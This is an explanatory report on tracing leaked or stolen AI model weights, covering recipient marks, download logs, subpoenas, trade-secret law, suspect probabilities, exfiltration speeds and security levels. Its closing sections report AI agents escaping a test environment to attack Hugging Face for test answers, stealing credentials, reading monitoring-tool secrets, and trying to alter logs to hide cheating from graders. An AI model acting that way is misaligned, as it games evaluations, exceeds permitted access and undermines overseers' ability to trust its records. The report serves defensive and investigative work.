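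It is unclear how well the questions survive ordinary changes to the model. After further training on Alpaca, a common collection of instructions and replies, Nasery and colleagues found that the model still gave 77% of the answers when they had inserted 1,024 questions, and over 60% when they had inserted 8,192. But Gloaguen and colleagues could seldom detect the same kind of mark reliably after further training or quantising to 4 bits.

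The two groups used different models, training data and standards of success, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer can't choose what a leaker will do to the model, so relying on the better result would be unwise. Colluders also seem likely to retrain the model they have combined, and Nasery and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### What the developer has to decide

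Giving each recipient a personal download link is easier than marking each copy, because everyone can download the same files. But as the LLaMA leak showed, the only evidence may then be a small script that the leaker forgot to remove. A mark in the weights is copied along with them, so it doesn't depend on the leaker leaving other files in place.

Storing a separately marked copy of the full set of LLaMA files for each of 1,000 recipients would take about 235 terabytes. A developer could avoid most of this by storing one original and adding the mark when someone downloads it, or by marking only one file in the set. Methods that train the mark into the model also need computing time for every copy. Chen and colleagues found that five passes of training were enough for their digit model, but even a short training run takes a lot of computing for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

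Each marked copy also has its own hash, so recipients can no longer check their download against a published hash, and any two who compare hashes will discover that their files differ. But the hash alone is enough to trace an unaltered file. Meta could have traced the unaltered LLaMA files in the torrent by changing a single weight very slightly in each recipient's copy and recording the hashes. A developer that marks its files should probably use personal links as well, since its server logs would then show who downloaded which copy and when.

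The developer must next decide how much quality to give up for a more durable mark. When Nasery and colleagues inserted 1,024 questions while keeping the model close to its original weights, the model scored 61.1 on the benchmarks and kept 77% of the answers after further training. Without that restraint, it kept 97% but scored only 58.0. The first option looks better for most developers, because a copy that still gives 77% of the expected answers should be easy to distinguish from the rest, and every honest user would notice a worse model.

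The developer also has to decide whether to tell recipients about the marks. Nuida describes deterrence as one purpose of such codes, and a mark that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Recipients who know about the marks may also guard their copies more carefully, and researchers have a fair claim to know that their copy differs slightly from their colleagues'. But a warned leaker may try to remove the mark or look for someone else's copy to post.

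As a sensible compromise, the developer can announce that every copy is marked without saying what or where the mark is, much as Mensch mentioned Mistral's watermark without describing it. The developer has to be just as careful after a leak. Nasery and colleagues assume that a secret question may become useless once the developer has asked it, because whoever runs the suspect model can learn to block it. If the developer publishes its evidence, the same questions could therefore fail in the next case.

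## Finding the person who released the copy

A recipient mark or a personal download link often leads to an organisation rather than a person. Suppose a developer traces a leaked copy to a university laboratory with twelve members. The laboratory applied for the model using a shared e-mail address, so all twelve could open the e-mail containing the link. The copy could have been released by any of them, or by someone who stole a password or received a forwarded e-mail.

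To find the person who released the copy, an investigator needs ordinary records of who did what and when. Other organisations hold most of these records, and many delete old ones automatically, so an investigator who waits a few months to ask may find nothing left.

### Following the records

The developer can start with its own delivery and download records, though its cloud storage company may hold some of them. The e-mail system records the address and when the message was sent. The storage server's log can list every request for a file, including the time, the amount of data sent and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection.

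Suppose the log lists three full downloads through the laboratory's link. Two came from the university's network, and one came late at night from a home broadband connection. The late one is worth following up, but it may have been a student working at home. The other two are harder to trace because hundreds of computers at a university can share one public IP address. Only the university's IT department can work out which computers were used, and only if it still has its logs for the minutes when the downloads took place.

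The developer may also have no download log. Amazon's S3, a widely used storage service, doesn't record individual downloads unless the customer turns on logging. A developer has to do that before sending out the first copy. It should also keep the logs for a long time. Mistral's leaked model, for example, was about four months old when it appeared online.

Investigators next check the access logs inside the recipient's organisation, which cover logins to the mailbox and the file server, remote connections, door badges and network traffic. A record of who copied the weights off the server would be the most useful, but many servers don't record who reads a file unless an administrator has configured them to. Network traffic logs can partly make up for this, because a full set of weights can take hours to upload and network equipment often logs how much data each computer sends. A quantised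 copy is much smaller, though, and someone who carries the weights out on a portable drive sends nothing over the network.

The university owns these logs and may not want to share evidence against its own staff. The developer can't insist unless its licence gives it a right to inspect them or a court orders the university to hand them over. Whoever manages the laboratory's server may also be one of the twelve, so it would be sensible to ask the central IT department to copy the logs before anyone in the laboratory hears about the leak.

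Even complete logs show only which account or badge was used, not who used it. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that prosecutors said in March 2024 that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had a colleague scan his badge three times to make it seem he was in the building. They also alleged that, to avoid detection, he copied confidential material into Apple's Notes program and converted it to PDFs before uploading it. They said he uploaded more than 500 files over about a year, and that Google learned of some of the uploads only in December 2023.

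A suspicious log entry can have an innocent explanation too. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 and accused a former employee of downloading dozens of files before leaving to join OpenAI. According to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI подала в суд на Apple, обвинив её в краже коммерческой тайны*, OpenAI replied that Apple had encouraged employees to keep work files on personal devices and cloud accounts, then accused them of theft when the files were still there after they left. Whether or not Apple did this, the practice is common enough elsewhere that investigators should find out what people in the laboratory normally did with the model before giving much weight to a download.

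The website that hosts the leaked file has records of the account that uploaded it. These usually include an email address, the IP addresses used to register and log in, and sometimes payment details. Few leakers would register under their own name, so the IP addresses are often the most useful of these records. An internet provider can match an IP address to a subscriber if it still has a record of which customer was using it at the time. If the uploader used a VPN, a service that passes on its customers' traffic under its own address, the IP address will belong to the VPN company, which may keep no logs.

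A torrent has no host that investigators can ask about the uploader, but the people sharing the file can see one another's IP addresses. An investigator who joined in the first few minutes might find only one computer with the complete file. A day later there could be hundreds, and the investigator would have no way to tell which one had it first.

An investigator who needs records from three organisations in turn can therefore lose the last set while waiting for the first. US authorities can require an internet company to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the demand. A private developer can only ask for records to be preserved, but it should ask every company that might hold relevant ones, in writing, on the first day.

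Interviews usually work best after investigators have secured the logs, because an interview warns the person who did it. An internal investigator at Google questioned Ding about the uploads. ABC News reports that Ding said he had made them as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. Prosecutors alleged that soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

Interviews can also clear people. Somebody in the laboratory may remember that a visiting student had the mailbox password, or that the professor forwarded the link to a colleague abroad, neither of which would be in the file server's logs. Investigators should ask all twelve the same questions before telling any of them what the logs contain. An innocent person can then give an account that matches the records without having seen them.

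### Making a website name an account holder

Most websites won't give a user's details to a private company that merely asks. Section 512(h) of title 17 of the US Code gives copyright owners an unusually quick way to compel disclosure. The owner files three things with the clerk of a federal court: a copy of a takedown notice identifying the copied work, a draft subpoena, and a sworn declaration that it wants the alleged infringer's identity and will use it only to protect its copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk must promptly issue the subpoena, which requires the website to hand over whatever information it has that identifies the user. The owner doesn't have to file a lawsuit, and no judge considers the request unless someone objects.

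Twitter used this procedure in March 2023, the same month that LLaMA leaked, after a GitHub user called FreeSpeechEnthusiast posted parts of Twitter's source code. On 24 March Twitter had GitHub take the code down and applied to a federal court in California for a subpoena, which the clerk issued within days. In its application Twitter asked GitHub to identify the person who had posted the code and anyone who had downloaded it. The New York Times reported that the code had apparently been public for several months, so some of GitHub's older logs may already have been gone. Neither company is known to have said who, if anyone, the records identified.

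Twitter had already received a subpoena of this kind itself. In 2020 a pseudonymous critic of an investor posted photographs on Twitter, and a company claiming the copyright in them sought the critic's identity. Twitter objected, and in 2022 a federal judge cancelled the subpoena, partly to protect anonymous speech. A person who posts stolen weights has a much weaker claim to that protection, but someone who leaked a model to expose wrongdoing might persuade a judge to examine the request closely.

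The subpoena works well against a host such as GitHub or Hugging Face but badly against an internet provider, because several federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't apply to companies that only carry other people's data. A developer could therefore get an IP address from Hugging Face in a week or two but be unable to use the same procedure to find out whose connection it was.

### Copyright or trade secrets

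Copyright covers source code, but whether it covers model weights is unsettled, and no US court is known to have decided the question. US copyright protects original work by a human author, but a computer calculates the weights during training. A developer could argue that its engineers shaped the result by choosing the data, the architecture and the training settings. Its opponent could answer that nobody chose any particular weight, and that copyright doesn't reward effort or expense. The second argument seems somewhat stronger to me under current law, but a court could reasonably accept either one.

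The uncertainty over whether weights are protected by copyright may not matter at first, because the clerk checks only the paperwork. If the website refuses or the account holder objects, a judge would have to consider the question. A developer can reduce the risk by relying on other files that leaked with the weights. The LLaMA torrent contained Meta's download script, and the repository in NovelAI's notice of November 2022 contained server code, both of which are ordinary software. If the leaker posts only the weights, the developer is left with the weaker claim based on the weights alone. The sworn declaration may also prevent the developer from giving the leaker's name to their employer, because the developer promised in it to use the name only to protect its copyright.

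Trade secret law suits weights better. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and it doesn't require a human author. After a gated release, the developer would probably have the most trouble proving that it took reasonable steps. A leaker's lawyer would ask how carefully the developer vetted applicants and why it sent a link to a shared mailbox, and could cite Arthur Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly". Posting the weights can also end their secrecy, which makes it hard to take legal action against strangers who download them later, although the leaker remains liable.

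In a trade secret case, the developer has to sue an unnamed defendant, usually called John Doe, and persuade a judge to allow subpoenas to identify the defendant. This takes longer than getting a subpoena from a clerk, which isn't an option in these cases, but the developer can then subpoena internet providers and e-mail companies as well as hosts, and so follow the whole trail. US privacy law still prevents those companies from giving a private litigant the contents of anyone's messages.

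A court can also order people to stop using what they took. In its suit against OpenAI, Apple asked the court to ban the use of its documents and order their return, according to Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026). The Insider reports that the court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, though it has not decided whether OpenAI stole any. Such an order is useful against a single competitor that can be found and fined, but much less useful against files shared by torrent.

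The developer can instead go to the police. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, and the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced four counts against Ding, each carrying up to ten years in prison. Criminal investigators can get search warrants, as the FBI did for Ding's house and Google Cloud account, and so reach files and messages that a civil litigant can't. But the developer gives up control over the timing and what becomes public.

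### The odds against one of twelve people

Suppose the records point to one member of the laboratory, Anna, whose account copied the weights from the server to a laptop the evening before the leak. How likely is it that she released them?

Before anyone looked at the logs, there was no reason to suspect her more than the others. If the leaker is one of the twelve, the odds against her are 1 to 11, or about 8%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the log would contain such an entry if she were the leaker, and a 1% chance if she were innocent. The entry is then 50 times likelier if she did it, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by that number:

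1/11 × 50 = 50/11

The odds are now 50 to 11, a probability of 50/61, or about 82%. Skipping the first step and using only the "50 times likelier" figure would give 50/51, or 98%, which would be right only if there had been a 50% chance that Anna was the leaker before anyone opened the log.

The factor of 50 also depends on a guess about how often innocent members of the laboratory copy the model to their laptops. If they do so one evening in ten, the factor falls from 50 to 5 and the probability to 31%. Investigators should also check whether any of the other eleven accounts copied the weights that evening. With the original figures, the probability rises to 90% if none did and falls to about 48% if one did.

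A stolen password is a harder problem. If investigators start by allowing a 20% chance that an outsider was using one of the twelve accounts, the original 82% probability that Anna released the copy drops to 66%, because an outsider using her account would have left exactly the same entry. More logs from her account can't raise the probability above 80%, because they would look the same whether the user was Anna or someone with her password.

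Evidence from a different source can strengthen the case against a suspect. Suppose the host's records show that someone uploaded the file from Anna's home broadband connection, and that this is 20 times more likely if she was the leaker than if she wasn't. If the leaker must be one of the twelve suspects, this raises the odds that it was Anna from 50:11 to 1,000:11, or about 99%. Investigators can multiply the earlier odds by 20 only if the new evidence is independent of the evidence they already have. A login record and a file-copying record from the same session are not independent, so multiplying their factors would count nearly the same evidence twice.

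Whether 82% is enough depends on what the developer wants to do. It is more than enough to suspend Anna's access to future models, since the developer can apologise and restore it if she is innocent. Even before having any evidence against her, the developer could reasonably suspend the whole laboratory, because the laboratory was responsible for the copy. The main reason to wait would be to avoid alerting the leaker.

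Dismissal would be the university's decision, and 82% seems too low for it. An employer that dismissed 100 people on evidence of that strength would expect about 18 of them to be innocent. A US civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, so 82% would nominally be enough, but a judge may well be uneasy about a calculation that relies on a guessed factor of 50. A criminal conviction requires a much higher probability than 82%.

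A public accusation needs the strongest evidence, because a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the accusation. Naming Anna would also do the developer little good, since it would not bring back any copies. At 82%, the sensible course is to keep her name private, ask the host for its records and talk to her.

### The recording device at OpenAI

An investigation can go much faster when the company owns the building, the cameras and most of the records, as in a case at OpenAI in autumn 2026. That case concerns recordings of meetings, not leaked weights, and prosecutors have not yet proved their allegations.

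According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

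The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. The room had no camera when someone placed the recorder there, but cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to use, nearly a dozen times in September. He had also used an office tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Neither fact is strong evidence alone, since employees routinely walk past rooms and look up calendars.

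OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The complaint alleges that it filmed Alfozan going in and checking behind the television. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* dates this to 5 October. Staff also opened an unattended bag and, according to the complaint, found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. This is much stronger evidence, because an innocent employee would have little reason to look behind that television and even less to carry a similar recorder. Investigators of a weight leak seldom get the chance to film the leaker returning, because the leaker doesn't need to come back for the file.

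OpenAI did not dismiss Alfozan until the day of his arrest. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that prosecutors had asked the court on 8 October to seal the case because he might flee, and that he had a flight to Saudi Arabia booked for 12 October. The Straits Times reports in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* that prosecutors cited as a precedent a former Twitter employee, accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the country before he could be charged. Alfozan's lawyer disputed that he was planning to flee and said he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November.

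On 13 October, four days after the arrest and with the FBI still investigating, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Constantin restates this as a claim that none were taken, which is stronger than what OpenAI said.

Later filings added allegations, but none involved model weights. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes a filing of 23 November in which prosecutors said Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. If so, the recording began well before anyone planted the device that OpenAI found. Prosecutors also said he appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and that they would need Dropbox's records to learn whether anyone else had opened the files. Alfozan denies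 stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he gave investigators access to his phone.

Alfozan is still charged only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade secret theft. A week later, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, since an engineer may have such material for his work, but prosecutors have not publicly reconciled the two. On 24 November the judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

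## What more serious leaks would look like

As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any at the time. The nearest known case is the break-in at Fireworks AI, where intruders reached incomplete weights belonging to some of its customers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers, from one model to another. The flaw could make an imitation cheaper to train, but it doesn't expose the original model's weights.

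The lack of a confirmed theft is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. Nobody knows how often developers notice thefts or announce them, but if they noticed one in four and announced half of those, each theft would have a 7/8 chance of never becoming public. Three separate thefts would then all stay secret about 67% of the time (0.875³ ≈ 0.67).

### Three scales of seriousness

One measure of a leak's seriousness is how far the model exceeds what people can already download. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58 points, on a widely used index of test results, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open-weight models it compared, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). A leak of Opus 5.5 would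 therefore have given the public a jump of about 12 points, while a leak of a closed model that scored 46 would have embarrassed its developer but added very little to what was already available.

The gap also shrinks as open models improve. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* said in July that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still lagged behind the American frontier but that China might be catching up. A single stolen model loses its advantage over time, so a thief who can also steal the next one is a bigger problem.

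An average over many tests can hide a much larger gap in one dangerous skill. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The company planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities, but anyone who had the weights could ignore that limit.

Some of the protection comes from software and instructions that a thief wouldn't get with the weights. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on an attack that its models carried out in July 2026, describes a test of how often models break into infrastructure they should leave alone. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the models with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions.

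The second scale is the skill and resources of whoever takes the model. A skilled thief leaves fewer traces and can do more with the weights. Holding a model with a trillion weights in memory at 16 bits per weight takes at least 25 chips with 80 GB each, so most hobbyists couldn't run a stolen copy.

Stolen weights would be most valuable to an organisation that has enough chips to run a frontier model but not to train one. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. At 25 chips per copy, 16,000 chips would run 640 copies of someone else's model. A shortage of chips might therefore make weights a more attractive target, though this is no reason to suspect DeepSeek of stealing anything.

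The third scale is whether the thief posts the copy or keeps it secret. Posting does wider damage because any criminal can download the file, but it also alerts the developer. If a model that is good at breaking into computers appears online, companies know what attackers have and can hurry to fix their systems. If a government secretly steals the same model, fewer people can misuse it, but the government's targets don't know they need to prepare. A thief who keeps the copy secret can also post it later or lose it to another thief.

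LLaMA was not the strongest model of its time, and passing it on took little skill, so its leak was serious only on the third scale. The hardest case to trace would be one where a skilled thief takes a frontier model and tells nobody.

### Noticing a secret theft

Lineage tests and recipient marks are useful only if investigators have a copy of the leaked weights, or can at least query a service that runs them. A thief who keeps the weights for private use provides neither, so the developer has to notice the theft before it can trace anything. The developer is probably most likely to notice while the weights are being copied out, because such large transfers are easier to detect.

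A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, about eight and a half times the 235 GB of the full LLaMA set. A 4-bit copy would take up 500 GB. Developers of closed models seldom publish how large they are, so a trillion is an illustrative round number.

Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so 2 TB is 16 trillion bits. Sending that much at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The table gives times for other speeds, assuming no interruptions.

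| Speed | LLaMA, all four sizes (235 GB) | Trillion weights at 4 bits (500 GB) | Trillion weights at 16 bits (2 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 22 days | 46 days | 185 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 5 hours | 11 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 31 minutes | 67 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | 27 minutes |

At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer could finish before anyone read the alert. Investigators could still use the alert to trace the leak to a machine, but only an automatic block would have stopped the theft. At one megabit per second, the developer would have months to notice the transfer, although one that slow is easier to miss.

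How much a transfer stands out depends on how much data the computer normally sends. Suppose a server answers a million requests a day with 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token. That is 4 GB of text a day, so the full 16-bit weights are as large as 500 days of answers. If the developer blocked everything above 8 GB a day, twice the normal amount, a thief sending the weights out through that server would need at least 250 days for the 16-bit model and about 62 for the 4-bit one.

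*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressing the weights makes this kind of theft more feasible. A thief who doesn't need the copy to run quickly, or to be quite as good as the original, can accept heavier compression than a business would. A developer that limits outgoing data should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, not the size of its own file.

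The same transfer is harder to spot on a research network, where engineers save new versions of a model during training and copy them between machines. Legitimate copying may move 2 TB several times a day, so the amount of data moved is weak evidence of a leak. The developer needs a record of where each copy went and who requested it.

If nobody notices the theft, the developer may hear of it months later from the police, an intelligence agency or someone who talks. It might also find a rival's service and use the answers to test whether it runs the stolen model, but it can't do this if a government uses the model only inside its own agencies. By the time the developer learns of the theft, the network logs may be gone, and it could be certain that it lost the model but not know where it went.

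### Early-access partners

A vetted partner that has received the weights is the easiest source to trace if the leaked copy turns up, because the developer has a list of recipients, its delivery records and perhaps a mark in each copy that identifies the recipient. If the copy doesn't turn up, the developer can't check it for a mark, and its own logs show only the approved delivery. The useful records are in the partner's systems, and the partner may not have looked at them.

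Developers can avoid this by letting partners use a model without giving them the file. Anthropic seems to have done so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which it considered too good at finding security holes for general release. Unauthorised people used it anyway. The case helps show what a developer can learn when the weights stay on servers that keep logs.

PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* dates the announcement of the partner programme to 7 April and Bloomberg's report of the unauthorised use to 21 April. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the users belonged to a private Discord channel and got in on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials, which the group combined with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training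 company.

They had therefore been using the model for two weeks when the public heard about it. Anthropic may not have known much sooner. It told AFP that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The wording suggests that journalists alerted the company, though it might have said the same if it already knew.

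The Decoder says that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Monitoring for hacking attempts would not have flagged these requests. Any signs of misuse would have been in who was logging in, from where and how often.

Anthropic could look up those things, and they should have led it quickly to the vendor and the contractor's account. They would be less useful for counting the people involved, because several people sharing a login can look like one busy user. As in Mistral's case, the public knows the kind of source but no names. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* cites a report that it was not clear which vendor was involved, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a result since.

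The extent of the access is also uncertain. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, while The Decoder reported no sign that the group had got beyond the contractor's environment. Both could be true if the contractor had permission to test several models.

Anthropic had approved about 40 companies to use Mythos. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. If 4,000 people had access, spread evenly across the companies, and each company had held its own uniquely marked copy of the weights, a perfect mark would have narrowed the source of a leak to one company, or about 100 people.

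Lindner also said that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China had already done so. He offered no evidence, and not every foreign agency has a contractor's login. But he is right that the group didn't need great skill. A state that wanted access could also have looked for a contractor, and would have had stronger reasons to keep its access secret.

### Employees of the developer

A developer already has most of the evidence when the suspect works for it, as OpenAI did when its staff found a recording device.

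A recipient mark is the evidence most likely to be missing in a more serious leak, because developers mark the copies they give out, but an employee can take the unmarked original. If every outside recipient had received a marked copy and an unmarked one appeared online, that would suggest a source inside the company or an intruder in its systems. The main alternative would be that a skilled recipient had removed the mark.

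The developer may also find it hard to tell theft from ordinary work. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expects laboratories to increasingly keep them inside data centres. An employee with a legitimate copy on a laptop can leave with it. If the weights are stored only in a data centre, the developer should at least have a record of any transfer out of it.

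An employee can spread the copying out over time, as prosecutors say Linwei Ding did at Google. Copying 2 TB over a year means moving about 5.5 GB a day, which might not stand out in the network traffic of an engineer who regularly handles large files.

Developers may not even know where all their copies are. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had locked down the weights of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. It then found another, little-used version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. Since OpenAI overlooked this version during an emergency, with outside specialists helping, other companies probably have forgotten copies in normal times too. If one of those leaked, it's unlikely that anyone would notice quickly.

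Some people with access to the weights may also manage the logs and could alter them. A developer can reduce this risk by sending the logs to a separate system that those people can't change. Even then, identifying the employee who leaked a model may not reveal where it went. Someone who sold it to a foreign government could lose their job and go to prison without ever saying who had the copy.

### Outside intruders and states

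In 2024 RAND defined five levels of attackers who might steal a model and five matching levels of security. A system at Security Level 3, for instance, can probably stop most operations by attackers at level 3.

| Level | Kind of operation | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One hobbyist with several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
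| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion |

The descriptions in the middle column are now more reliable than the budgets, because the scheme predates AI systems that can carry out an attack largely by themselves, and $10,000 probably buys a good deal more skilled hacking now than it did in 2024. A contributor to the RAND report warns in an essay for IFP, a US think tank, that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources.

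The levels help with tracing because attackers at different levels leave different evidence. Criminals usually want money, so they have to offer the model to a buyer or demand a ransom from the developer. Either gives investigators a message, an account or a payment to follow. Criminals may also reuse tools and servers from earlier crimes that the police know about.

A state that wants the model for itself never has to contact anyone. Its operators can log in with an employee's stolen password and route their connection through hacked servers in several countries. The developer's records would then lead first to the innocent employee, and next to a small company that didn't know its server was being used. Investigators would have no website to subpoena and usually nobody they could arrest.

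Another government may hold whatever evidence exists. An intelligence agency might see the weights arrive, or hear officials discuss them, but be unable to say so without exposing how it knows. A public attribution would then probably name a country rather than a person.

Developers disclose little about how well they could resist such attackers. The speaker in *Security* notes that laboratories don't publicly state which of RAND's levels they have reached, so she offers her own estimate. The IFP essay proposes a national "sprint" to reach Security Level 5, which suggests that companies aren't there yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to define that level's requirements. It describes Level 5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations, so even a company that fully met the standard would have no guarantee of stopping them.

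OpenAI's report on the July attack is one of the more specific recent statements by a developer about its own weaknesses. OpenAI concluded that certain controls needed strengthening and that research work often ran without the safeguards it uses for products. On 19 July, its agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from its systems. The agents started inside the company's network, so the incident didn't test the defences an outside intruder would first have to get through. But it suggests that an intruder who got past those defences in July could have got far into OpenAI's systems.

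### AI agents acting without authorisation

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step as it goes. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers when some of the agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the test answers. They took credentials, source code and private data. Neither company has announced that a frontier model's weights were stolen, but the case is the best public example of investigators tracing what agents did.

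Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its automatic monitoring linked several suspicious signals. Its staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack and roughly what they had done, but not which model was behind them. The rest of this account comes mostly from OpenAI.

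| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity on its own systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the companies compare evidence |
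| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models carried out the attack |

On 9 July, OpenAI's agents began storing material for the attack in somebody else's account on another service. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents eleven days later, nine days after the first commands, and published the attribution the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

Three matches supported the conclusion. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because it knew an attacker had taken them. Its investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored their files. OpenAI was a customer, so the server name alone might have had an innocent explanation, but the stolen credentials in its agents' files are much harder to explain that way.

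Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done, and OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but hadn't known to check them. The two companies traced the attack quickly because they talked to each other. A company whose agents had attacked someone on purpose would not have called the victim, and Hugging Face might then have had only a server name and a suspicion about who was responsible.

Some luck was also involved. The alert of 19 July came from actions that targeted OpenAI's own systems and were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection, although Hugging Face would probably have asked about the server name eventually.

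The nine days also exclude earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several. By OpenAI's account, the agents posted their first message to one another on an internal server on 12 May, 68 days before the alert. On 26 May they wrote a file to Hugging Face without permission. On 5 July staff opened a security incident after the internal server failed. They then rebuilt the server, and within three days the agents were on the internet again.

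OpenAI could identify its agents as responsible and name the models that had been running. A research model that it never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI also had the agents' step-by-step written reasoning, which human thieves rarely leave behind. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

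Such records need checking. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. It says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. On 19 July, however, agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Investigators would be wise to compare an agent's own account with logs on a system it could not have reached.

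If an agent copied a model's weights to an outside server, the developer might be able to identify the exact run, the task, the time of the transfer and the address the weights went to. But the developer would get no further records once the copy was running elsewhere. A person might also have caused the transfer by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent read. Investigators should therefore check what the agent read, as well as what it did, before concluding that it acted alone.

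The amount of material to search can be enormous. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the end of the month it had disclosed that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had got onto the open internet. Anthropic already had the transcripts but began this search only after another company's agents had made the news.
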